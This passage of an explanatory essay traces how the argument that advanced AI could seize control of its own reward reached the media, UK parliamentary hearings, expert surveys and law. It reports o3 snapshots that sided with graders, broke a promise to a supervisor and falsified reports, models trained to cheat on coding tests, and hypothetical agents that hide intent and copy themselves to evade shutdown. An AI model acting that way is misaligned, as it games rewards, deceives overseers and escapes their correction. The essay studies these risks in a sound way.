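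They applied this to four snapshots from one training run of OpenAI's o3, all without safety training. Later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether it conflicted with the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The results changed much less over the run when the documents described conflicts between those other authorities.

The researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular file-editing tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. A late snapshot broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early snapshot the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.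 *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account on OpenAI's alignment blog, describes a late snapshot that answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number, because a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even ones.

Højmark and colleagues also examined models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. For one model, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 percentage points in the unmodified version to 86 in the trained version. For another, it rose only from 2 to 15.

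These results support Cohen's disputed claim that reinforcement learning can produce a system that represents its grader and acts on beliefs about it, even against its developers' wishes. They also suggest that this tendency develops gradually and varies between models. However, the evidence about how it changes during training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short programming exercises. The researchers' definition of reward-seeking also includes models that please the grader for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. No model in these tests tried to secure its reward against all future interference, so the later steps of the 2022 argument still rest on reasoning rather than experiments.

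### From "likely" to "will"

Oxford's engineering department announced the paper carefully. Its announcement, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, opens by describing the subject as AI that does not yet exist, and qualifies the conclusion with the words "subject to several assumptions". Its example is a camera that detects human smiles instead of the magic box. An agent might glue a photograph of a smiling person onto the camera, and then eliminate any real person who might take it off.

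Cohen's summary on Twitter in September 2022 was more dramatic but also conditional. He wrote that "under the conditions we have identified", the conclusion was much stronger than that of any earlier publication, and an existential catastrophe was "not just possible, but likely". Those conditions were the six assumptions and an agent far more advanced than any that existed.

Headline writers left out the condition in Cohen's statement. Felton (2022), in *Google Deepmind Scientist Warns AI Existential Catastrophe "Not Just Possible, But Likely"*, put his last words in the title and most of the rest of the sentence underneath, omitting the opening phrase that contained the condition. Tangermann, in *Google and Oxford Scientists Publish Paper Claiming AI Will "Likely" Annihilate Humankind*, quoted the full sentence in the article but not at the top. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, also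 dropped "likely" from its headline, which Slashdot reproduced as *Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity* above long extracts from the story.

The articles were more accurate than their headlines. Felton explained the screen and the printed number clearly. Motherboard quoted Cohen's sentence with its condition, and ended by telling readers that the argument depended on a long list of assumptions, almost all of which the paper itself describes as "contestable or conceivably avoidable". Readers who saw only the headline would have thought that scientists at Google had predicted the end of humanity.

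Motherboard also introduced a mistake by telling readers, as background, that the most successful AI models of the day were generative adversarial networks, or GANs. In a GAN, developers train one program to produce something, usually an image, and a second program to judge it. GANs had been important in image generation, but by September 2022 the best-known language and image models used other designs, and Cohen and colleagues were writing about reinforcement learning. GANs and reinforcement learning are easy to confuse because both involve a system that receives a grade. Stealth Optional then presented Motherboard's background as the paper's subject, writing that "the study looked at how GAN-style systems grade themselves".

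A smaller error appeared even in The Decoder, where Cohen and Hutter wrote the article themselves. The Decoder's summary below their text describes an AI that "gives itself feedback", but in their argument people set up the feedback and the agent seizes control of it.

The public dispute that followed was about DeepMind's connection to the paper. Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper* reports that the company asked Motherboard to remove its name. A spokesperson said that the paper listed Hutter's DeepMind affiliation in error, that he had contributed only in his university role and that the authors had requested corrections. Cohen asked for a similar change. Motherboard kept its headline because it corrected headlines only for factual errors, and Hutter's own website described him as a senior researcher at DeepMind. DeepMind declined to say whether it agreed with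 the paper. Vice compared the affair with Google's firing of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru in 2020 after a dispute over a critical paper.

Both sides had a point. A DeepMind researcher had co-written the paper, but it was not DeepMind's research, and phrases such as "Google and Oxford scientists" gave its conclusion the authority of a company that had not endorsed it. The requests that Vice reported were about the affiliation, and the words "Will Eliminate Humanity" remained.

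### The hearing of 25 January 2023

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee began an inquiry into the governance of AI on 20 October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The inquiry's page on the UK Parliament website, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, mentions concerns about biased algorithms, a lack of transparency and unexplained decisions, but not extinction. Cohen and Osborne were the first witnesses at the first public hearing. The MP Aaron Bell pointed out that their written evidence had already used the words "catastrophic" and "existential risk".

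Another MP, Tracey Crouch, asked Cohen about the risks AI systems pose to their users and to people who encounter them in everyday life. According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's transcript, he answered that superhuman AI carries a different class of risk, "which is that it could kill everyone". He explained that a dog trained with treats learns to do what earns them, but if it finds the treat cupboard, it no longer needs to do what its owner wants. If someone tries to train a bear in the woods with a bag of treats, the bear will probably take the bag. An AI that could take control of its own feedback would be in the bear's position, and would then direct as much energy as it could towards keeping control.

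Osborne had earlier told the MPs about a dog in Paris in 1908 that received a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine, and then began pushing children in so that it could rescue them. A better rule about when to give the dog steak would have fixed its behaviour. The bear story illustrates a different problem, because the bear can take the bag of treats whatever the rule for handing them out.

Cohen's bear analogy summarizes the paper well. It keeps the difference between a task and its reward, and Cohen also told the MPs that the outcome depended on the AI being able to gain power and interfere with its feedback. But he left out the paper's six assumptions, the step in which the agent tests its two explanations, and the disagreement among researchers over whether trained systems pursue reward at all.

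Crouch took Cohen to mean that nobody could reduce the risk, but Cohen said it could be reduced. His most useful point for lawmakers was that the dangers he had described came "only from a specific subclass of algorithms", namely "long-term-planning artificial agents using a learned model of the world". Systems that only make predictions, or that imitate people, fell outside this class, and he thought they could supply enormous economic value. A law could name the dangerous class without waiting for an agreed definition of AI. It could also set rules for how developers design their algorithms, so that regulators would not have to decipher the finished model.

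Osborne had given the committee different advice at the start of the session, when he recommended governing AI case by case, according to its application. After Cohen spoke, Osborne gave the example that the police should perhaps not use facial recognition. Cohen's rule would apply to a design regardless of its use. The two approaches can coexist, but an MP who remembered only Osborne's would not easily have seen how Cohen's fit with it.

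Cohen's boundary has also become harder to draw. Developers trained o3, the language model that Højmark and colleagues studied, first to predict text written by people and then with reinforcement learning, so it belongs partly to the class Cohen considered safe and partly to the class that worried him. A law based on his distinction would now have to specify how much reinforcement learning and long-term planning puts a system in the forbidden class.

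Stephen Metcalfe, who co-chaired a cross-party parliamentary group on AI, referred to "your 'Terminator' plot" and asked whether people could simply pull the plug. Cohen agreed that today they could, but said that a system much cleverer than people would avoid arousing suspicion while the plug still worked, and might first copy itself to a machine that nobody knew about. "I think this is an unrealistic scenario," Metcalfe replied, and returned to asking whether repeated tests could make up for not understanding how a model works. Cohen said that repeatability was worth having, but that running a system through tests would not help much if the worry was that it might do something catastrophic.

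Metcalfe did not explain which part he found unrealistic. He may have doubted that such a system would ever exist, that it would pursue reward, or that it could escape. These doubts concern different premises, and Cohen had a separate answer to each, but the MPs had heard the argument as a single story that they could only believe or disbelieve as a whole.

Bell compared fears about AI to old fears that the particle accelerator at CERN would accidentally end the universe. Cohen said that the concern about CERN went away when academics looked closely, but the concern about AI did not. This was too simple, because Turner and others had looked closely at the paper's argument and rejected it, and Cohen had debated some of them online.

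Bell also doubted that regulation could work, since it would have to be global and some countries might ignore it. Cohen asked him to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that actually killed everyone, and said there would be no space race to reach it if everybody understood what it did. Asked about the bleak scenario, Osborne said it was realistic and that advanced AI could pose as much risk to people as people had posed to the dodo. He hoped countries might come to see it as comparably dangerous to nuclear weapons and regulate it similarly. He had said earlier that AI far more capable than people was a prospect for this century, though not an immediate one.

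### The committee's two reports

The MPs, whose committee was by then called the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, published their first findings on 31 August 2023. *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023) lists twelve challenges for policymakers, beginning with bias and privacy and ending with the "existential challenge". The MPs did not describe the list as a ranking, but they included a claim about human extinction in an inquiry that had set out to study biased and unexplained decisions. This cannot be attributed to the hearing alone, since the Center for AI Safety had published its extinction statement in May.

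The summary covers the twelfth challenge in one sentence. "Some people think that AI is a major threat to human life," the MPs wrote, and if that is a possibility, governance needs to protect national security. The sentence is fair, and the "if" makes it conditional, but the MPs don't explain why "some people" hold this view.

National security was also an odd heading for Cohen's argument, because it usually concerns what enemies might do, and the button on Mars kills everyone, whoever presses it. Cohen and Hutter had advised armed forces not to expect that they or their adversaries could use such an agent as a weapon, since a weapon has to be something its user can direct, as well as destructive. Osborne's comparison with nuclear weapons was closer to the committee's way of thinking.

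The opening chapters quote Osborne several times, mainly on the state of the technology. The MPs cited his remark that AI was "very far from human-level intelligence", his warning that "predicting the future is a mug's game", and his observation that the technology had repeatedly exceeded expectations. They wrote that people should not view AI as "a form of magic" or as something that creates sentient machines capable of improving themselves and making independent decisions. They described it as a tool that people instruct and whose outputs people use. The reward argument requires an agent that makes its own decisions, though not a sentient one. The MPs disagreed with Cohen about whether AI could be such an agent, but did not discuss his reasons.

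The next day, Cozier (2023) covered the report under the headline *UK Committee calls for international cooperation to address existential challenge of AI*, which combined the committee's eleventh challenge, on international coordination, with its twelfth, the existential challenge. Unlike Motherboard, which had turned a conditional argument into a prediction, Cozier's headline made no prediction, but it presented the last of the twelve challenges as the purpose of the report.

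The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, on 28 May 2024, shortly before a general election. The MPs wrote that existential risk might not be an immediate concern but that policymakers should not ignore it, and that policy and regulation should focus mainly on "the here and now". This was more of a position than they had taken in their 2023 report, because they were now advising the government on how much attention to give the problem, though not on what to do about it. Neither report's summary mentions reward or long-term planning agents.

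Two of the final recommendations went against Cohen's advice. He had hoped for international standards that would keep everyone away from the dangerous designs, but the MPs now thought that a global regime for AI might be neither realistic nor desirable. They also recommended accepting that nobody can inspect the reasoning of some AI systems and concentrating on checking their outputs. That is sensible for most AI, but Cohen had told the MPs that tests would not help much with the one class that worried him.

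The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had ordinary reasons to leave his proposal out. The government's approach relied on existing regulators, each responsible for its own sector, and none of them is in charge of how an algorithm is designed. The MPs had also heard from 33 witnesses, and most of the twelve challenges involved products that people were already using. The committee published the government's response on 10 January 2025, after Labour had replaced the Conservatives in office.

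In April 2024, less than eight weeks before the committee's final report, Cohen made the narrow proposal in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* with Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell. They wrote about long-term planning agents rather than AI in general, and argued that it was unsafe to rely on testing the most capable ones. An agent that recognised a test could behave well until it was over, and one that did not might be dangerous to test. They proposed that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

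## The survey figure that became "half of AI researchers"

A percentage is much easier to repeat than the argument with several steps that MPs had to follow when they questioned Cohen. In March and April 2023, a historian, two technology campaigners and a physicist told large audiences that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction. The figure came from one question in a 2022 survey, and 162 people had answered that question. A much larger survey later gave nearly the same result for that question and lower results for similar ones. But when a US senator wanted a number in 2026, he quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, rather than a survey.

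### Two questions about extinction

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the survey between June and August 2022. According to its report, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the group contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17 per cent.

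In one question, respondents had to assume that machines would someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100 per cent probability among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst outcome was 5 per cent. About 48 per cent of respondents gave it at least a 10 per cent chance, and 25 per cent gave it no chance.

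To find out what people meant by "extremely bad", AI Impacts gave some of them one of two narrower questions. The first was about the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The median of its 149 answers was 5 per cent. The second was about the same outcomes, but only if caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The median of its 162 answers was 10 per cent.

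These medians are in the wrong order. Losing control of an AI system is one way that AI advances could cause human extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. No individual contradicted themselves, because different people answered the two questions. AI Impacts suggested that the gap could come from chance or from a well-known error in which a more specific story seems more probable because it sounds more typical.

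### Half of whom?

Of the 162 people who answered the question about control, 81 (half) gave a probability of 10 per cent or more. Turning that result into "half of AI researchers" takes three more steps.

The 162 have to resemble the other respondents, and they probably do, because AI Impacts chose at random who received which question. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the share among all respondents was probably between 42 and 58 per cent.

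The respondents also have to resemble the people who did not reply, and random assignment does not ensure that they do. If half of the 738 respondents would have given at least 10 per cent, that is 369 people, or 9 per cent of everyone contacted. The true share would be 9 per cent if every non-respondent would have given a lower number, and 91 per cent if every one would have given 10 per cent or more. Neither extreme is plausible, but only evidence about the non-respondents can narrow the range.

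Finally, authors at two conferences in one year have to resemble AI researchers in general, of whom there are probably hundreds of thousands.

The claim also depends on which question is cited. The median answer to the question about AI advances was 5 per cent, so fewer than half of the people who answered it can have given 10 per cent or more. A better-supported claim would have been that nearly half of the 559 people who answered the broad question gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. That claim is less frightening because extinction is only one example of such an outcome.

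### The plane and the asteroid

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who had appeared in the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*, did most to spread the figure. The Center for Humane Technology, the non-profit they co-founded, dates their talk *The AI Dilemma* to 9 March 2023. A transcript of the talk opens with the claim that 50 per cent of AI researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance that "humans go extinct from our inability to control AI". The same claim is the first of the "major takeaways" on the center's podcast page. This version specifies loss of control as the cause but omits disempowerment, so it presents answers about people surviving without power as answers about extinction.

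On 24 March 2023, Harris and Raskin published *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* in *The New York Times* with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. They asked readers to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it gave it a 10 per cent chance of crashing. They restored the reference to disempowerment, in brackets, but left out the cause. They also attributed the figure to half of "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". More than 700 people had taken the survey, but only 162 had answered that question. AI Impacts had selected them because they had published at a conference, whether or not they had any connection to a leading company.

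A month later, the physicist Max Tegmark used an asteroid as the comparison instead of a plane. In his *Time* article *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) wrote twice that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction. He linked to the survey but did not mention disempowerment or loss of control.

BroBible's headline, *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*, also dropped the 10 per cent. Without that figure, the claim sounds stronger but is weaker, because anyone who gives extinction from AI a probability above zero believes AI could cause it. On the survey's broad question, three-quarters of respondents gave the worst outcome some chance.

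Both comparisons also make the number seem more authoritative than AI Impacts claimed it was. Aircraft engineers have test flights and crash records, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit, but AI researchers had no record of superintelligent systems succeeding or failing. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (Sundin, May 2023) likened asking them to asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet. That analogy is a little unfair, since the Wright brothers would have been correct to think that aircraft could kill people, but they could not have given a useful crash rate.

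The survey became one of the most widely quoted in the field. AI Impacts lists five *New York Times* pieces that cite it, and others in *The Economist*, Bloomberg, Vox and Politico.

The "half of AI researchers" sentence seems to appear rarely in hearings, official reports or legislators' statements. Senators did discuss extinction. At a July 2023 hearing, Richard Blumenthal spoke of "potentially even human extinction", but he was describing what the witnesses had written, according to a *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing*. That December, the Senate held a forum on "doomsday scenarios", where Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) said extinction was the most likely outcome if developers built smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment. The *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) from ITIF, a technology think tank, recommended first getting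 a better understanding of how AI might cause a catastrophe.

The sentence may still have reached officials in private. Harris and Raskin showed their slides to the heads of institutions in Washington before releasing the recording, and such meetings rarely leave a transcript. But the public record gives no good reason to attribute any particular law or decision to the survey.

### The critics and AI Impacts' replies

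Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, examined the survey's data in April 2023. In the Techdirt article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, she called the "half of AI researchers" claim false and said *The New York Times* and *Time* should issue corrections. She pointed out that the questions set no deadline and did not explain "disempowerment", and that some respondents were students. She also cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who had noted that the claim was based on responses from only 81 people.

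The response rate for this question was close to the survey's overall 17 per cent. Sundin mistakenly reported 4 per cent, dividing the 162 answers by all 4,271 people contacted. Most respondents were never shown the question, so they should not be counted as declining to answer it. Similarly, if a pollster asks half of a sample about schools and the other half about taxes, the response rate does not fall by half.

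Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, made this point in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which mainly discusses a larger survey from 2023. She also gave several reasons to doubt that worried researchers had been much more likely to reply. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk. Only about 10 per cent of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had given the subject little or no thought gave the same median estimate for extinction or disempowerment as everyone else, 5 per cent.

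The last point is the most persuasive, because people who have hardly thought about a danger are unlikely to take a survey in order to publicise it. It does not rule out the opposite bias, in which sceptics stay away. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions for the 2023 survey and declined to take part. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. When AI Impacts later asked non-respondents why they had not taken part, only 12 replied. Two said they wanted to avoid effects they expected from such research, such as attention shifting from other problems to long-term risks. Grace thinks such people are a small share of non-respondents, but 12 replies are too few to establish that.

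AI Impacts' defence is also weaker for 2022 than for 2023. In 2023, 95 per cent of respondents reached the end of the survey, where the narrower extinction questions appeared, so almost nobody can have quit in annoyance at them. In 2022, only 73 per cent finished. If everyone who left early would have answered below 10 per cent, the share answering 10 per cent or more would fall from about half to about 36 per cent. But they may well have left for reasons unrelated to the extinction questions, such as the survey's length.

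Critics also objected to AI Impacts' funding. MIRI handles its finances, and its donors include Open Philanthropy and other funders concerned about existential risk. Grace replied that such funding was easy to get, so AI Impacts had little reason to please anyone. She added that much of the survey money went on $50 payments to respondents, which were meant to reduce bias. Funders' interests may affect which subjects a survey covers, though funders cannot change the answers of the 738 respondents. AI Impacts publishes the questions, so readers can judge this for themselves.

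The wording is a more serious problem. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam who took part in 2023 and regretted it, complained that the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. Respondents may therefore have given probabilities for quite different events. Grace concedes that some respondents mentioned catastrophes other than extinction, and that summarising the results as a "risk of extinction" can mislead.

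### The larger survey

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023, after ChatGPT and two open letters had made the subject famous, and invited authors from six publication venues instead of two. Of the people it reached, 2,778 responded, or 15 per cent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. It combines answers to four questions to report that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

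The 51 per cent came from the question about control that Harris had used, which 661 people answered this time. The share was 47 per cent for the question about AI advances in general and 41 per cent for a new version limited to the next 100 years. The broad question about "extremely bad" outcomes produced the lowest share, 38 per cent, down from 48 per cent the year before.

The small sample in 2022 had therefore not been very misleading. "Half of the researchers who answered" remained accurate for the question Harris chose, as did "more than a third" for all four questions. The critics were right that Harris and Tegmark had used the question that produced the highest figure.

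Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that junior researchers were more likely to answer the survey. She was right, but it made little difference to the result. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69 per cent as likely to take part as researchers in general. Of those who did take part, 59 per cent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, compared with 58 per cent of all participants and 48 per cent of those with 20 or more years in their field.

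IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reported the new figure, 5 per cent, as the mean prediction. It was actually the median, and the mean was higher, at 16.2 per cent, because a minority of very high answers raises the mean but hardly changes the median. For example, if five people answer 0, 1, 5, 10 and 64 per cent, the median is 5 and the mean is 16.

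The survey also contains strong evidence that its forecasts are unreliable. Respondents collectively gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not give the same chance for every *occupation* until 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting and that their predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth".

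They also describe an experiment by other researchers in which college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Those who first saw examples of rare events, such as the chance of dying by lightning, gave estimates nearly a million times lower. Grace doubts that AI researchers' answers would shift so much, since many of them gave answers well above 5 per cent and they have more practice with numbers, but nobody has shown that they wouldn't.

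### One person's number

Individuals' estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe had also become public. People in the field call such an estimate a p(doom). *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, carefully gives the 2022 survey result as 48 per cent of respondents to the "extremely bad" question, then lists p(doom) figures from well-known scientists.

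The best-known figure is Hinton's, which *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) gives as a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI leads to human extinction within three decades. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists it without the three-decade timeframe, beside figures of up to 20 per cent from Elon Musk, 25 per cent from Anthropic head Dario Amodei, and over 10 per cent within a decade from Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger.

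Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, brought Hinton's figure of 10 to 20 per cent to the US Senate. In a statement on X that Kashmir Reader reported, he cited it as the odds of AI wiping out humanity. On 30 April 2026 he hosted a panel of American and Chinese scientists at the Capitol and asked whether the figure might be an exaggeration.

Tegmark, who was on the panel, replied, "They're not exaggerating it," according to Citizen Portal's *Experts tell Senate HELP committee unchecked AI development could threaten humanity* (2026), an AI-written summary. Citizen Portal's *Expert witness warns unregulated AI could pose catastrophic risk* quotes more of his answer, in which he said the risk "that we basically end civilization as we know it" was probably a lot more than 20 per cent if development continued without regulation. He cited a recent paper by his team at NeurIPS.

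Tegmark had answered about a different outcome from the one Sanders asked about. The end of civilisation as we know it includes extinction and many outcomes short of it, so its probability should be higher than that of extinction even if Tegmark and Hinton agree completely. But a listener would reasonably have concluded that Tegmark was raising Hinton's estimate.

The other panellists discussed safety methods rather than the odds of catastrophe. According to Citizen Portal, David Krueger of the University of Montreal said that researchers could not reliably align autonomous AI agents with human goals. A scientist joining from Beijing said there was no scientific evidence of a way to make superintelligence safe. Senators can check claims like these with other experts, but they have no way to check a p(doom), which is one person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

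Citizen Portal also describes the panel as a Senate health committee hearing. It was Sanders's own event, and the mistake makes it sound like a formal inquiry.

Three years earlier, Tegmark had cited "half of AI researchers". Hinton's estimate had probably become more useful to campaigners and politicians because he is famous and his estimate has no sample size or response rate for critics to attack. But the lack of a sample also makes it weaker evidence about what the field believes than the survey, which at least recorded the researchers who answered zero.

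### The forecasts of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Its paper, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, defines a catastrophe as more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period dying by its end. The median expert gave an AI-caused catastrophe a 2 per cent chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow and AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work, the median expert put the chance at 10 per cent.

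In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk also surveyed attendees, who were mostly leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median chance of 25 per cent that humanity would die out or permanently lose power before 2100. Individual answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. The question did not mention AI, so the 25 per cent covers every cause. People who attend a summit on existential risk have also usually concluded already that the risk is high.

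| Who answered | What they estimated | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022, cited by Grace and colleagues | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same 2022 study | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023, surveyed by Grace and colleagues | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI | 100 years | 5% |
| AI experts, 2026, surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
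| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| Hinton | Extinction caused by AI | Three decades | 10–20% |

All the group figures are medians. The estimates differ partly because the groups disagree and partly because they answered different questions. Someone could consistently put the chance of 800 million people dying at 10 per cent and the chance of extinction at 1 per cent.

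### What a legislator can learn from a percentage

The surveys are good evidence against the idea that only a few eccentrics in AI worry about catastrophe, and Grace gives this as her main reason for running them. In the 2023 survey, 70 per cent of respondents also said that society should give AI safety research a higher priority.

A legislator who hears only about extinction, though, will get a distorted picture of researchers' opinions. In the same survey, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and 86 per cent thought that AI spreading false information, for instance through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern.

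The percentages are much poorer evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Dietterich doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and argued for funding research that would assess each risk properly. Grace answers that any AI policy already relies on someone's guess about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. Both can be right, since governments will have to make some decisions before the research Dietterich wants is finished.

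For some decisions, it hardly matters which estimate is correct. With a world population of 8 billion, even the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, which is easily enough to justify funding research. The choice of estimate matters more for measures with serious drawbacks. A law that cut the risk by a tenth would prevent 3 million expected deaths on the superforecasters' figure and 80 million on a figure of 10 per cent. A pause that seriously delayed new medicines might be worthwhile at the higher risk but not at the lower one.

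That calculation depends on the "tenth", and a p(doom) gives no information about it. The Forecasting Research Institute's two scenarios are more informative because they show how the estimate changes with the speed of progress. Forecasters attributed the fivefold difference partly to rapid progress leaving less time for policy and society to adapt. But progress might be slow because the technology turned out to be harder than expected, rather than because governments were holding back systems that companies know how to build, so a law slowing AI down would not necessarily cut the risk by four-fifths. Forecasters could estimate the risk with and without a specific bill, and a legislator would learn more from those two estimates than from another average.

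## From the 2023 extinction statement to "loss of control" in law

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that was even easier to repeat than a percentage: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." By March 2026 the European Union, California and New York had adopted texts on how AI companies should handle part of the same fear. Those texts refer to people losing control of AI models, and their definitions do not mention extinction.

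### A sentence without an argument

The statement carried weight mainly because of who signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the two people who wrote the standard AI textbook, professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia. No leader of Meta had signed. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* puts the total at more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers.

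The organisers left out the argument on purpose. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they wrote that people find it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, and that a "succinct statement" could help. HOLO reported that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told *The New York Times* that a short text could unite experts who disagreed on specifics. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, its announcement on the forum LessWrong, the center said it also wanted to bring the subject "further into the overton window", the range of ideas people can discuss without seeming eccentric.

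The 2023 statement contains no probability, date or account of how AI would kill everyone. People who put the chance of extinction at 1 in 1,000 could sign it alongside people who put it at 1 in 2, whether they feared a machine that resists shutdown or a terrorist using a chatbot. This breadth made the coalition possible, but it also means the signatures are evidence only that many well-informed people wanted governments to take the danger seriously.

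Hendrycks gave reasons separately, so people who read only the one-sentence statement would not have seen them. Bova (2023), in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity*, reported that Hendrycks had emailed CBS MoneyWatch a list of "numerous pathways" to large-scale harm, including AI-designed bioweapons.

The center's press release also made a stronger claim than the statement. Its headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which compares the size of the two dangers, whereas the signatories had compared their priority. A government can sensibly give two dangers the same priority when one is smaller but more neglected. The release did restore one qualification by specifying "advanced, future AI systems", and the center also called it crucial to address the harm AI already does.

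Journalists and MPs dropped the qualifications from Cohen's argument when they retold it, whereas the extinction statement's organisers removed the qualifications before publishing it. A politician could therefore quote the statement accurately without passing on any argument.

### The sentence in the European Parliament

On 13 September 2023, two weeks after the Commons committee had put its "existential challenge" last in a list of twelve, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen read the whole one-sentence extinction statement to the European Parliament (*2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, 2023). She attributed it to hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts. Before reading it, she said that AI would improve healthcare, boost productivity and help address climate change, then warned against underestimating the "very real threats".

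The signatories of the 2023 extinction statement had said what governments should prioritise. Von der Leyen quoted their sentence in full, but offered it as evidence that the threats were real.

The speech is a clear case of policy uptake, since the Commission drafts European law, but it is much weaker evidence of influence. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before the statement. The Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the rules for general-purpose models in September 2023, so the speech could have affected those rules. But the Act's wording about control came from a different document.

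### Two advisers in London

In Britain, people carried the claim into government. In April 2023, the technology investor Ian Hogarth published an essay in the *Financial Times*, "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *FT We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, describes it as focusing heavily on the technical problem of alignment. Hogarth ended the essay by writing about his sister, a doctor who died of brain cancer in 2015, and said he understood why people want to believe that a superhuman intelligence could solve humanity's biggest problems.

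On 18 June Hogarth became chair of the UK's new Foundation Model Taskforce. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* says that ministers had committed an initial £100 million in April, both to seize the "extraordinary opportunities" of cutting-edge AI and to advance its safety. On Twitter, Hogarth described the same money as "£100m to spend on AI safety", leaving out the opportunities. His thread, quoted in *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*, also asked safety researchers around the world to get in touch, and those most likely to answer already took the risks seriously.

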